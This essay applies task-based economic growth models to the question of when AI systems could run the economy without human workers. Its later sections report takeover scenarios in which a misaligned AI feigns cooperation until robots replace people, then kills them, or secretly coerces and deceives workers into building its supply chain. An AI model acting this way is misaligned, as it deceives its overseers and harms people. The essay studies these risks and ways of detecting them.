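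Growiec gives photography and bookselling as real examples. Kodak automated parts of its work for decades and employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, while a team of fifteen founded Instagram, which lets people share pictures with no human help. Borders automated its stock control and invoices, but Amazon, in his account, automated the whole service. These examples are less convincing than the model, because Amazon employs huge numbers of warehouse workers and drivers, and Instagram depends on phones and data centres that people build. Whether a task counts as fully automated depends on which steps are included in it.

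### Automation in bundles

In the models so far, a worker who gives up one task stays just as good at the others. Philip Trammell, in *Workflows and Automation*, assumes instead that doing a task makes people better at related ones. His example is a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it (it appeared in *The import of cross-task productivity*, a 2026 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution).

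Suppose a programmer spends four hours writing code and four hours debugging it, and a language model becomes able to write the code. If the programmer can debug the model's code as quickly as their own, they save four hours. If debugging it takes six hours, they save two. If it takes eight, they save nothing and may as well keep writing the code themselves. Once the model can also debug, the programmer saves all eight hours, so automating debugging saves a further four to eight hours.

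Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, get a similar result from a different assumption. In their model the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. (The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.) When a machine takes over a task, the worker has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better.

A small workshop shows how this leads firms to automate several tasks at once. One worker does three tasks, and the quality of each equals the fraction of the day spent on it. The day's output is worth $1,000 times the three qualities multiplied together. A machine can do any task at a quality of 0.8 and costs $180 a day.

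| Tasks done by machine | Value of the day's output | Left after paying for machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $37 | $37 |
| 1 | $200 | $20 |
| 2 | $640 | $280 |
| 3 | $512 | −$28 |

The workshop gains from renting two machines but not from renting only one. A third would make things worse, because a worker who spends the whole day on one task does it better than the machine. If machine quality rose gradually from 0.5, the workshop would rent none until quality reached about 0.63, and then rent two at once.

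*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) attributes the same jumps in gains to the order of tasks. AI can run several neighbouring steps as a chain once it does them reliably, so the gains arrive only after its quality passes a threshold. Two firms with the same share of automatable tasks may gain very different amounts, depending on whether those tasks are next to each other.

None of this changes the long-run break, because people still limit output for as long as they keep an essential task. But it does mean that the automated share can lag well behind what machines could do and then catch up in steps. If machines fully automate an economy's thousands of workflows at different dates, these steps combine into a smooth rise in total output. Output would jump visibly only if one advance completed the automation of many workflows at once. Trammell thinks automation on a larger scale would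 bring even bigger gains if machines can learn from each other's experience and do a wider range of tasks than any one person.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, since the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable. The Marginal Revolution post *O-Ring Automation* cites this as further evidence that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. But in the parcel example, the workers' share also rises, from 50% to 67%, just before it starts falling towards zero. Pay for bottleneck work should rise whether automation stays partial or eventually becomes complete, as long as people still have a bottleneck to work on.

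### Whether the last stretch pays

Firms may never want to automate the last part of a task, even if they could. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that AI models improve predictably with more data and computing power, but with steeply diminishing returns, so near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than good accuracy. A firm therefore pays for more accuracy until the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves, and people handle the remaining uncertainty.

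Suppose a firm pays inspectors $100,000 a year, and a system that automates a fraction a of their work costs $1,000/(1−a) a year. The firm does best by automating 90% of the work, which costs $10,000 and saves $90,000. Automating 99% would cost $100,000 and save only $99,000.

Li and colleagues test this logic on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They identify 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and use a survey of 3,778 workers and experts to find out how accurately each task must be done. If each firm builds its own system, the work worth automating accounts for only about 11% of the wages paid for these tasks, and most of the savings come from partial automation. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation.

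The paper's own results on scale weaken the conclusion. If all firms share one system, its cost per firm drops, the share of wages worth automating rises sharply, and firms that adopt it typically automate a large majority of the task. In the illustration, a hundred identical firms sharing one system would automate 99% of the inspection instead of 90%. A hundredfold rise in wages relative to the cost of AI would have the same effect.

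People then always keep some of the work, but their share keeps shrinking. With this made-up cost curve, it shrinks half as fast as the ratio of wages to the cost of AI rises. If that ratio grew by 15% a year, firms would automate about 7.5% of the remaining work each year, which is the critical speed in the running example. Growth would then be as fast as in a fully automated economy, even though no firm had fully automated anything. Expensive accuracy prevents the break only if costs stop falling or fall too slowly.

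### Data that accumulates by itself

In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines learn from data that is a by-product of production and never wears out. Every time somebody does a task, they add data that makes machines better at it, so workers gradually train the machines that replace them.

Whether this leads to full automation depends on σ and on η, which measures how strongly extra data improves machines. If σ is at most 1/η, people's share of tasks goes to zero. With η = 0.5, for instance, this holds for any σ up to 2. When extra data has diminishing returns, η is below 1, so complementary tasks always meet the condition.

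In the other models, complementarity between tasks keeps people necessary. Here it has the opposite effect, because the economy must keep producing the tasks that machines do badly, and that production generates the missing data. If tasks are good substitutes instead, the economy shifts towards tasks that already have plenty of data, machines improve further at those, and people may keep some tasks for ever.

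If data from one task also helps machines do similar tasks, and chains of such links connect every task to every other, full automation follows whatever the value of σ. Weak links can still delay it for a long time, during which machines take over a core of closely related industries and people do most of the work elsewhere.

With a fixed amount of capital, people's share of tasks falls slowly towards zero, following a power law (in proportion to some power of time). If it fell in inverse proportion to time, it might be 10% after 10 years, 1% after 100 years and 0.1% after 1,000. The fraction of remaining tasks automated each year would also shrink towards zero, eventually dropping below any critical speed. If capital can grow, however, saving and data reinforce each other, and output becomes infinite on a definite date even if tasks are strong complements.

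The disagreement with Li and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because in both models people still do some work at any given date, since machines good enough to do that work are not yet worth their cost. Li and colleagues ask what firms would choose at given prices when they have to buy data. The data model follows the same kind of choice over centuries, while data accumulates for free. It assumes that ordinary work leaves a usable record, which is more plausible for call centres than for plumbing.

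### Work that growth can do without

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, moves the break to a point below 100%. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.)

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or growing food, is essential for growth, so output can't keep rising unless the amount of this work also rises or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, without its price rising excessively. He shows that machines eventually take over all bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may stay with people permanently.

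Suppose machines do all the essential work in an economy, and output equals K plus 2 units for each concert that people perform. If concerts make up a tenth of all tasks, the automated share of tasks, β, stays at 0.9. Output still grows at the fully automated rate, because concerts don't limit the rest of production. In Restrepo's model, the threshold is reached when the last bottleneck task is automated, which may happen when β is well below 100%.

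This result needs a production function other than the CES formula, which makes every task bottleneck work. If σ is below 1, output can't grow without limit while any task stays fixed. If σ is 1 or more, it can, but the value of an extra unit of the fixed task then also rises without limit. With the CES formula, machines in Restrepo's model would therefore take over every task. How far the threshold moves depends on how much real work resembles the concerts, which nobody has measured. Fortune (2026) reported him as arguing that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo himself calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of it never will be.

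Once the last bottleneck is automated, people and machines change from complements to substitutes, as in Growiec's model. A worker who does a task that would otherwise take a thousand units of compute then earns what those units would earn, and labour's share of income goes to zero.

By Restrepo's rough figures, the switch appears to be some way off. He puts the economy's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would have 8,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all computers. Computing capacity would have to double 13 to 23 times to match them, assuming brains and chips do equally useful work per operation, which may be far from true.

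In *Discussion*, a comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) loosen its assumption further. They argue that output can grow without limit if machines do a large enough set of tasks, even if people still do others. Sport, for example, may always need human athletes, because human struggle is part of what people pay to watch. In one production function they describe, automating any single task would be enough.

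In Restrepo's paper, wages adjust gradually as chips accumulate if AI can already do the work but compute is scarce. If compute is plentiful but no AI can do the work yet, wages change abruptly once one can.

### When computing power runs short

Restrepo's conclusion depends on unlimited growth in compute, and Thompson and colleagues doubt that this is safe to assume. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. The chips that run AI have held up better, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for a lack of hardware, and between 2014 and 2023 they helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, but algorithms have theoretical limits too. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks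 for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Bara (2025) argues in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that if replacing everyone in an essential physical task would take more compute than will ever exist, some people will keep doing it. The proof is shaky because it considers an economy whose output grows without limit, which is impossible when compute and labour both have a maximum. The condition still holds, because machines can't do work that needs more compute than there is.

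In Bara's numerical example, an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much compute as an hour of mental work, and compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over the mental half of the economy after 11.5 years, when labour's share of income falls from 100% to 50%, and the physical half after 92 years, when it falls to zero. If compute doubled every year instead, the two takeovers would come after about 3 and 27 years.

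Bara presents these different compute requirements as a departure from Restrepo, but Restrepo's model already allows each kind of work to need a different amount of compute. People remain necessary permanently only if some bottleneck needs infinite compute or if compute stops growing. If compute stops growing, output does too, whether people do 1% of the tasks or none, so complete automation no longer changes the long-run growth rate.

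### New tasks for people

Machines might also keep taking over old tasks forever without running out of them. In *The Race between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2015), this is possible because new, more complex tasks keep appearing that people do better than machines. Railways, for example, replaced stagecoaches but also needed engineers, repairmen and conductors.

Their model has a mechanism that keeps automation in step with the invention of new tasks for people. When automation runs ahead, wages fall relative to the cost of capital. This makes it more profitable to invent such tasks and less profitable to automate, so the labour share recovers. Long periods of fast automation can therefore be temporary. But if automation becomes easier to invent, the economy may settle at a higher β and a lower labour share.

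Acemoglu and Restrepo find some support in US data. In 2000, about 70% of computer software developers' jobs were new compared with 1990. Occupations with more new kinds of jobs grew faster, and the extra growth accounts for 29% of the rise in total employment between 1980 and 1990.

Growiec objects that this assumes machines can never do new tasks at first. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, of which people do 20. Each year machines take over one human task, and one new task replaces an old automated one. If people do every new task, β stays at 0.8. If machines can do half of the new tasks from the start, people run out of work after 40 years, and if machines can do all of them, after 20. Past evidence on new occupations can't show whether machines will be able to do new tasks from the start, because no earlier machine could do a new job as soon as it was invented.

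### What limits output after people

Suppose that machines do reach the last task. Aghion and colleagues list several reasons why growth might still not explode.

One assumption is that new ideas may become harder to find. Research has been compared to fishing, in which AI may be a better fisherman but doesn't put more fish in the pond. Some of the difficulty might disappear, because human researchers have to spend longer and longer learning what is already known and an AI could absorb far more of it, but the rest would remain.

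The value of φ matters greatly for an AI that works only on improving itself. Suppose its ability, A, starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year, and the yearly change is proportional to A^(1+φ). With φ = 0.5, ability becomes infinite after 20 years. With φ = −2, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, ability doubles after 15 years, doubles again after another 60 and takes another 240 to double a third time, so there is no explosion even though no person takes part.

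Trammell showed that ideas becoming harder to find wouldn't prevent a growth explosion in an economy where machines do all the research and make all the goods.

The laws of physics are a more serious obstacle. Aghion and colleagues note that computers became about 10¹¹ times faster between 1943 and 2016 without any acceleration in economic growth. Power stations improved far less, and Carnot's theorem limits the share of heat they can turn into work. With steam at 600°C and cooling water at 27°C, the limit is 66%. A plant that is 45% efficient at those temperatures could therefore get at most 46% more work from the same fuel.

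Because physical tasks are also essential, a superintelligent AI might become unlimited at mental work while output hardly changes. For output to explode, the AI would have to keep improving physical tasks without limit. Aghion and colleagues show that output does explode if physical productivity rises with the AI's ability, but they also suggest that physical productivity may have a maximum.

If machine productivity has a maximum, growth in a fully automated economy stops accelerating but continues. In the running example, if A can never rise above 2, that economy grows at 0.2 × 2 − 0.05, or 35% a year. An economy that keeps a fixed share of human tasks eventually stops growing, so the break at β = 1 remains even though growth no longer explodes.

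A fixed supply of something essential does more to undermine the threshold. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals, which people can't produce by working harder. The ceiling formula applies to a scarce material just as it does to scarce workers. Suppose an economy with σ = 0.5 and A = 1 has one unit of labour and one of some material. People do 1% of the tasks, and another 0.1% depend on the material. Unlimited capital can raise output only to about 9,900. If machines take over the human tasks, the ceiling rises to a million, but growth still ends.

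This economy would grow quickly for a while. It has the same equations as a 99.9% automated economy with one worker, so if it starts with 1,000 units of capital, growth falls to half the fully automated rate after about 42 years. In reality, the length of this fast growth would depend on the supply of the material and on whether machines could recycle or replace it.

The table below lists what each assumption does to the break. Unless it says otherwise, tasks are complements.

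| Assumption | Effect on the break at β = 1 | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| β and A stay fixed, and only labour is scarce | Long-run growth jumps from zero to sA − δ | Aghion and colleagues |
| Each task has complementary parts | The break comes at the last part of the last essential task | Growiec |
| Doing one task makes people better at others | Output also jumps as machines complete each workflow | Trammell, in *Workflows and Automation* |
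| The qualities of tasks multiply | Firms automate in bundles, so β rises in steps | Gans and Goldfarb |
| Near-perfect accuracy is very expensive | β stays below 1, but may approach it as AI gets cheaper | Li and colleagues |
| Production creates the data that machines need | β tends to 1, and growth explodes if capital can grow | *Data-Driven Automation* |
| Some work is not a bottleneck | The break moves below β = 1, to the last bottleneck | Restrepo |
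| Compute has a maximum | Growth ends with or without human tasks, so the break in growth disappears | Bara; Thompson and colleagues raise the possibility |
| People keep inventing tasks that machines can't do | β never reaches 1 | Acemoglu and Restrepo |
| Ideas get harder to find | No explosion from self-improvement alone, but the break remains | Aghion and colleagues |
| Machines' productivity has a maximum | Growth at β = 1 is steady instead of explosive, and the break remains | Aghion and colleagues |
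| An essential material is in fixed supply | Full automation raises the ceiling without removing it | Thompson and colleagues |

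## What could be produced with no people working

The jump in long-run growth at complete automation takes decades of saving to appear, but if a misaligned AI killed everyone, production would fall at once because all human work would stop on the same day. The task model can be used to calculate output on that day by keeping the existing machines and setting labour (L) to zero.

### Setting labour to zero

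When σ is below 1, the human tasks add (1−β) × (L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ) to the bracket in the production function. The exponent is negative, so this term grows without limit as L falls to zero. The whole bracket has a negative exponent too, so output falls to zero. At σ = 1, output contains the factor L^(1−β), which is also zero when L is zero. When σ is above 1, the human term falls to zero and machines alone produce A × K × β^(1/(σ−1)).

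The table shows what 1,000 units of capital produce with no workers when A = 1.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| σ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| σ = 2 | 500 | 900 | 990 | 1,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1 or less, output without people is zero until every task is automated (β = 1), when it becomes A × K. This jump does not depend on accumulation over time, so it is a closer analogy for an AI losing its human workforce than the jump in growth is.

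The next table shows output per original worker as the workers are gradually removed. Each economy has σ = 0.5, A = 1 and 1,000 units of capital for every worker it started with.

| Workforce still working | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93 | 926 | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 505 | 992 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 91 | 911 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.9 | 501 | 1,000 |
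| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1.0 | 91 | 1,000 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

A 99.9% automated economy could lose 99 of every 100 workers and still produce 91% of its former output, but with no workers it would produce nothing.

This is the same order-of-limits problem as before, except that the number of workers falls towards zero instead of capital growing. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, so output per unit of capital depends only on capital per worker. Removing 99% of the workers raises capital per worker a hundredfold, which would otherwise take about 31 years at 15% growth.

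Wages don't reflect any of this. With everyone at work, people in the 99.9% automated economy earn only 0.1% of all income, because one worker more or less makes almost no difference to output. Their share of income measures that small difference, not how much output would be lost if nobody worked.

Restrepo ends his paper by remarking that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in a world with AGI nobody would miss us. The CES formula roughly supports his claim about today, since losing half the workers would cut output by about 40% with Jones and Tonetti's income shares for 2023 and σ = 0.3. In the 99.9% automated economy, the same loss would cut output by 0.1%, so that economy fits Restrepo's description of a world with AGI, even though it would produce nothing if everyone stopped working.

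In his own model the two tests agree. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output approaches

A × (Q + the compute it would take to replace the workers) + supplementary work

where Q is the economy's computing power. People now add to output instead of multiplying it. Without them, the last two terms vanish and A × Q remains. Restrepo shows that production ends up in this form whatever it looked like before, even if it started as Cobb–Douglas.

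### How few people would be enough

The output ceiling also shows how many people an economy needs. With unlimited capital, output equals A × L × (1−β)^(−1/(1−σ)). Solving for L gives

**workers needed = (1−β)^(1/(1−σ)) × output / A**

A natural target is what the original workforce would produce without automation, which is A units per worker. With 1% of tasks left to people and σ = 0.5, producing that much takes 0.01² of the original workforce, or 0.01%. At σ = 0.3 it takes about 0.14%.

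The number is smaller than 1% because the remaining workers can also do less of each task. At σ = 0.5, each human task needs only a hundredth of its original labour, and unlimited machine work in all the other tasks makes up the difference. At σ = 0.3, machines compensate less well, so each human task needs about a seventh.

For an original workforce of one billion, the formula gives:

| Automated share β | Workers needed, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
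|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37 million | 10 million | 464,000 |
| 0.99 | 1.4 million | 100,000 | 215 |
| 0.999 | 52,000 | 1,000 | Less than one |

Capital doesn't have to be unlimited. With four units of capital per original worker, β = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the economy needs 0.013% of the workforce, compared with 0.01% when capital is unlimited. It would need 8.5% to meet a more ambitious target, which is to keep half of the 926 units that the 99% automated economy produced with everyone at work.

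The number of workers needed falls smoothly towards zero as β rises, but production still needs someone until β reaches 1. The entry "less than one" arises because the formula treats labour as infinitely divisible. Suppose the leftover work is spread over 100,000 mines, power stations and cable junctions, and each site needs four people to cover all the shifts. The economy then needs 400,000 people even if the formula gives 1,000. Lee's mine in Chile is one such site.

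In her debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI population would need tens of millions of people to sustain it. Both think the figure is worth tracking, and the formula gives some idea of how it might shrink. Each tenfold cut in the share of tasks still done by people divides the number of workers by 100 at σ = 0.5 and by 27 at σ = 0.3. Going from 30 million people to 3,000 would require that share to fall 100-fold at σ = 0.5 or 630-fold at σ = 0.3. If machines took over 10% of the remaining tasks each year, this would take 46 or 64 years, respectively. At the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the past, it would take centuries.

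These figures assume that the AI population stays the same size. If its output grew by 20% each year while machines took over 10% of the remaining tasks, the number of people needed at σ = 0.5 would not fall. But an AI short of workers could reduce the number it needed by running fewer copies of itself.

### What counts as self-sufficient

Cotra calls AI systems self-sufficient if they could keep copying themselves with no people alive. This resembles a definition of AGI that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed in 2025. Cotra notes that her definition depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might know how to run a power station, but if people were still running all of them when they died out, the robots to replace them might not exist. She expects deployment to lag ability by no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers will be eager to automate their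 own work.

Even survival would be demanding for AI systems without people. Robots would have to repair and eventually replace the power supply, the buildings and the chips. AI systems might at first run more copies by using the same hardware more efficiently, but later growth would need new quartz mines, chip factories and power stations. Over the centuries, the AI systems would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and protect themselves against hazards such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take science well beyond what people know now.

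Producing something without people is therefore a weaker condition than self-sufficiency. The difference doesn't appear in the simple model, because there a machine does a task either as well as a person or not at all. Suppose instead that in the 99% automated economy from the earlier table, machines can do the last 1% of tasks, but only at a thousandth of a person's speed. Using machines for those tasks would cost about ten times as much as hiring people, so firms hire people, and the economy produces 926 units per worker. If everyone died, output would be highest with about a quarter of all machines moved to those tasks, and would then be 586 units per former worker.

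The next table repeats the calculation for worse machines. The last column shows how fast the stock of machines would grow if all output went into building more of them and 5% of them wore out each year.

| Machines' speed at the last 1% of tasks, compared with people | Output with no people | Loss of output | Yearly growth in machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't do them | 0 | 100% | −5% |
| One millionth | 8 | 99% | −4% |
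| One hundred-thousandth | 58 | 94% | 1% |
| One ten-thousandth | 253 | 73% | 20% |
| One thousandth | 586 | 37% | 54% |

Machines reach Cotra's "adequacy" (a loss below 100%) as soon as they can do the last tasks at all. But at a millionth of human speed, machines wear out much faster than the economy can replace them, and it slowly shrinks to nothing. Self-sufficiency begins at roughly a hundred-thousandth of human speed. This threshold is very low partly because the calculation lets any machine switch to any task at once, and partly because there are no people left to feed and clothe. Without people to feed and clothe, a fully automated economy with A = 1 that used to invest 20% of its output could also grow by up to 95% a year, instead of 15%.

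Cotra's "full automation" of AI research is a much higher bar. A leading AI company would have to be able to fire all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25%. In the table, the loss of output is that small only if machines do the last tasks at about 1/440 of human speed or faster.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra adds two milestones after adequacy. Parity comes when removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people. Supremacy comes when removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner now only makes the computer play worse. In the simple model, adequacy and parity arrive together. When machines take over the last task, the output lost by removing the workers drops from 100% to about 0.1%, while removing the machines would still eliminate almost all output. Every economy in the table that produces anything without people is also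 past parity, because people without machines would produce only one unit each.

Cotra expects the milestones to come further apart. For AI research, she expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The production of AI, from mines to chip factories, would follow once companies had built enough robots and put AI to work in enough places. She thinks supremacy in production would make it trivial for AI systems to take over the world if they wanted to, since every country would by then rely on an automated military.

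Applying either the model or the milestones to AI requires deciding which tasks to count, because an AI doesn't need some of them, such as hairdressing. If the tasks left to people were all like Restrepo's concerts, machines could support themselves at a β well below 1. But Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, doubts that anyone can separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Thousands of components go into them, and many industries far up the supply chain have little reason to automate. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will probably learn most of the remaining physical tasks at around the same time, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

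### The argument that dependence restrains an AI

An AI that can't survive without people has a strong reason not to kill them. A post from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues this in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The post replies that, in anything like today's economy, the AI would lose too. Power plants need people to run them and replace broken parts. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of the knowledge involved exists only in engineers' minds, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

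The L = 0 result supports this argument, provided that the leftover tasks are essential and machines can't do them at all. An AI could be far better than people at 99.9% of the work and still be unable to keep itself running. The AI Impacts author adds that even an AI that thought it could do all the work would be taking a risk by relying on that without having tried it. Better robots would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the work also takes know-how. Most people have hands that could make chips, but very few know how to make them.

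Trying out the whole supply chain would also be hard to hide. The author argues that people would find it much easier to notice an AI running its own chip factory or power grid than to find out whether it was lying about its goals. If so, a misaligned AI's dependence on people would delay an attack and also force the AI to do something visible first.

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies may already have trained AI on the workers' unwritten knowledge, because automating those jobs would be profitable, and that AI may also become good enough at learning by trial and error to rediscover it.

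Two bloggers extend the argument into reasons for an AI and people to cooperate. In *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng writes that every advanced chip depends on machines that only ASML makes, and that ASML needs more than 5,000 suppliers. A factory that can use these machines costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build. dnhkng concludes that a superintelligent AI would need a working economy, and that neither side could safely turn on the other. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, apxhard argues that conflict is risky because people are hard to predict, so keeping them happy is the AI's safest course. He considers it insane to suppose that an AI could replace its whole support system with robots all at once.

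All these arguments assume that the AI cares about its own future. The AI Impacts author accepts this, and points out that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek power. But people sometimes commit murder-suicide, and the author doesn't rule out an AI doing the same.

### How the dependence could end

An AI that holds back from harming people because it depends on them will do so only as long as it depends on them. In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a misaligned AI waits while the US government uses it to industrialise quickly and build large numbers of robots. The AI doesn't have to push hard for this, because people wanted the robots anyway. Once there are enough robots, it kills everyone with a biological weapon and carries on industrialising.

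A reader of *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, a post arguing that AI would need people, describes the same order of events. The AI would first use robots to maintain itself and its power supply, then build a factory to make more robots, and kill people only once it could do without them. In both accounts, the AI's dependence on people affects when the catastrophe happens more than whether it happens.

This makes it hard to learn much from an AI's good behaviour in the meantime. An AI that valued people and one that was waiting for enough robots would both keep the economy running and people content. The argument for restraint implies that an AI will cooperate for as long as people are essential, and *AI 2027* predicts the same.

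Being able to see the preparation protects people less if companies do it for commercial reasons, because a chip factory run entirely by robots would look like a business success. The AI Impacts argument about detection applies best to an AI that tries to build its own supply chain, and much less well to one that gradually takes over the existing supply chain with the approval of those who own it.

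An AI's dependence on people may also protect far fewer of them than it seems to. In the running example, a 99% automated economy with plenty of capital could use 100,000 workers to match the output of a billion people working without machines. An AI that needed only those workers would have no practical use for anyone else. Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing helpers becomes a serious concern.

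The AI Impacts author thinks it would be hard to enslave or persuade everyone with the necessary skills, because they live all over the world and presumably disagree about a lot. This is a good objection while the AI needs tens of millions of people, but it weakens as that number falls. The workers may not need special skills. Cotra and Lee discuss a society where an AI makes all the decisions and directs unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

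An AI that needs people might keep them alive without treating them well. A reader of *The AI Apocalypse Myth* points out that people depend on animals too, and that this has left huge numbers of them living as livestock. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical work. In that case, the AI's dependence on people would rule out extinction but not takeover.

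An AI might also find ways around the supply chain. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems could develop tiny, partly biological, self-replicating machines by directing people and robots in laboratory research. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find a way, but says it might take decades. One reader of the AI Impacts post complained that its author had overstated the obstacles by not trying to solve them from the AI's position. For example, an AI might switch off most of its chips and keep them as spares, so that the existing stock could last much longer than seven years.

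Estimates of when AI will stop depending on people differ widely. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of it never happening. Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that they mainly need better software to make use of bodies that factories can already build. Lee thinks their hands, batteries and durability are also far from good enough. Even after a prototype could do everything a person can, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce the hundred million or more robots needed.

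None of these writers appears to use the task-based growth models to argue either side. Cotra comes closest, with her measure of output lost when people leave and her remark that people and machines are complements. Restrepo cites *AI 2027*, but only as an example of people imagining how AGI might change society. The newsletter Future Economist applies Jones's weak links to a different question about AI risk. It argues that the economic benefits of AI may have to wait until machines can do every task in a chain, while a single capability can be enough to cause harm.

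The models suggest that it would be hard to see in economic statistics when AI stops depending on people, because output hardly changes when machines take over the last tasks. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, another post arguing that an AI would have reason to keep people around, proposes the more direct measure of how often data centres, long-distance optical networks and power plants need people to step in. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain of AI production, work out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and track that number over time.

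## Where the growth model and an AI's dependence on people differ

The task models assume a known list of tasks, workers who can switch freely between them, and output that stops as soon as nobody works. An AI's dependence on people differs in several ways, some of which would make it end sooner and others later. Writers on AI risk have discussed some of these differences, but nobody appears to have quantified them, so the calculations here are inferences from the models.

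### An AI's own list of tasks

An AI needs chips, electricity, cooling, repairs and the materials for all of these, but not restaurants or hairdressers. If machines did every task needed to supply and maintain it, the AI could keep running while people still did other work, so its dependence on people would end before β reached 1 for the whole economy.

How much earlier the AI becomes independent depends on which tasks people keep longest. Suppose an economy has 1,000 tasks, an AI needs 300 of them, and machines take over tasks in random order. When people have ten tasks left, the chance that the AI needs none of them is only about 3%. With two left it is 49%, and with one left it is 70%. The AI would therefore usually become independent only just before the economy was fully automated.

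Tasks won't be automated in random order. AI companies and chip makers have strong reasons to automate their own production early, which would bring the AI's independence forward. But some of the work the AI depends on, such as mining or connecting cables in crawl spaces, may be the hardest for machines. In that case, the AI would need people until every task in the economy was automated.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) takes the idea of a shorter list furthest. Machines don't need a habitable planet, so in principle they could build their own industry on Mars, which has water ice, carbon dioxide, plenty of rock and perhaps nuclear fuel. For most of the time this took, they would still benefit from, and might depend on, factories, energy and scientific equipment on Earth. People would find it harder to interfere with the machines well before the machines could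 do without people.

An AI may also depend on more suppliers than it seems to. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the companies behind AI hardware, which include, besides ASML, TSMC, which is central to advanced chip manufacturing, and a few Korean and US firms that supply the fastest memory. None of them can replace another, so a supplier with a tiny share of the economy can matter as much to an AI as a whole industry does.

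dnhkng adds that these suppliers need other customers. A company that makes photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical used to print circuits, also sells to makers of cars, sensors and medical devices. If those customers disappeared, the company might drop the product altogether instead of making less of it. By dnhkng's figures, a chip factory can't survive for long if it runs at less than 50–60% of its capacity.

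This obstacle is mostly financial. A company closes a half-empty factory because it loses money, but an AI that controlled the factory could accept the loss. Cotra also expects AI companies to take over parts of their supply chain that are slow to automate. dnhkng estimates that approving a new supplier of chip-making chemicals takes two to three years and that building a plant to process rare earths takes seven to ten. Reliance on other industries would probably delay an AI's independence by years but not prevent it.

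AI companies also depend on people's savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) asks when automation can pay for its own continued development without savings from wages. If this development cost 20% of output and the owners of machines saved half their income, automation could finance itself once the capital share reached 40%. Jones and Tonetti put the capital share at 42% in 2023, so with these made-up numbers automation would already have passed the threshold, although people still did 19% of the tasks. People could also stop being needed as workers before they stop being needed as savers, because their importance as workers may fall faster.

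### Paying, deceiving or forcing people

An AI that still needed people could keep some of them working. Cotra points out that an AI might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needs, perhaps in secret. Most people who make chips today don't know who will use them, so workers making chips for an AI might not notice anything unusual.

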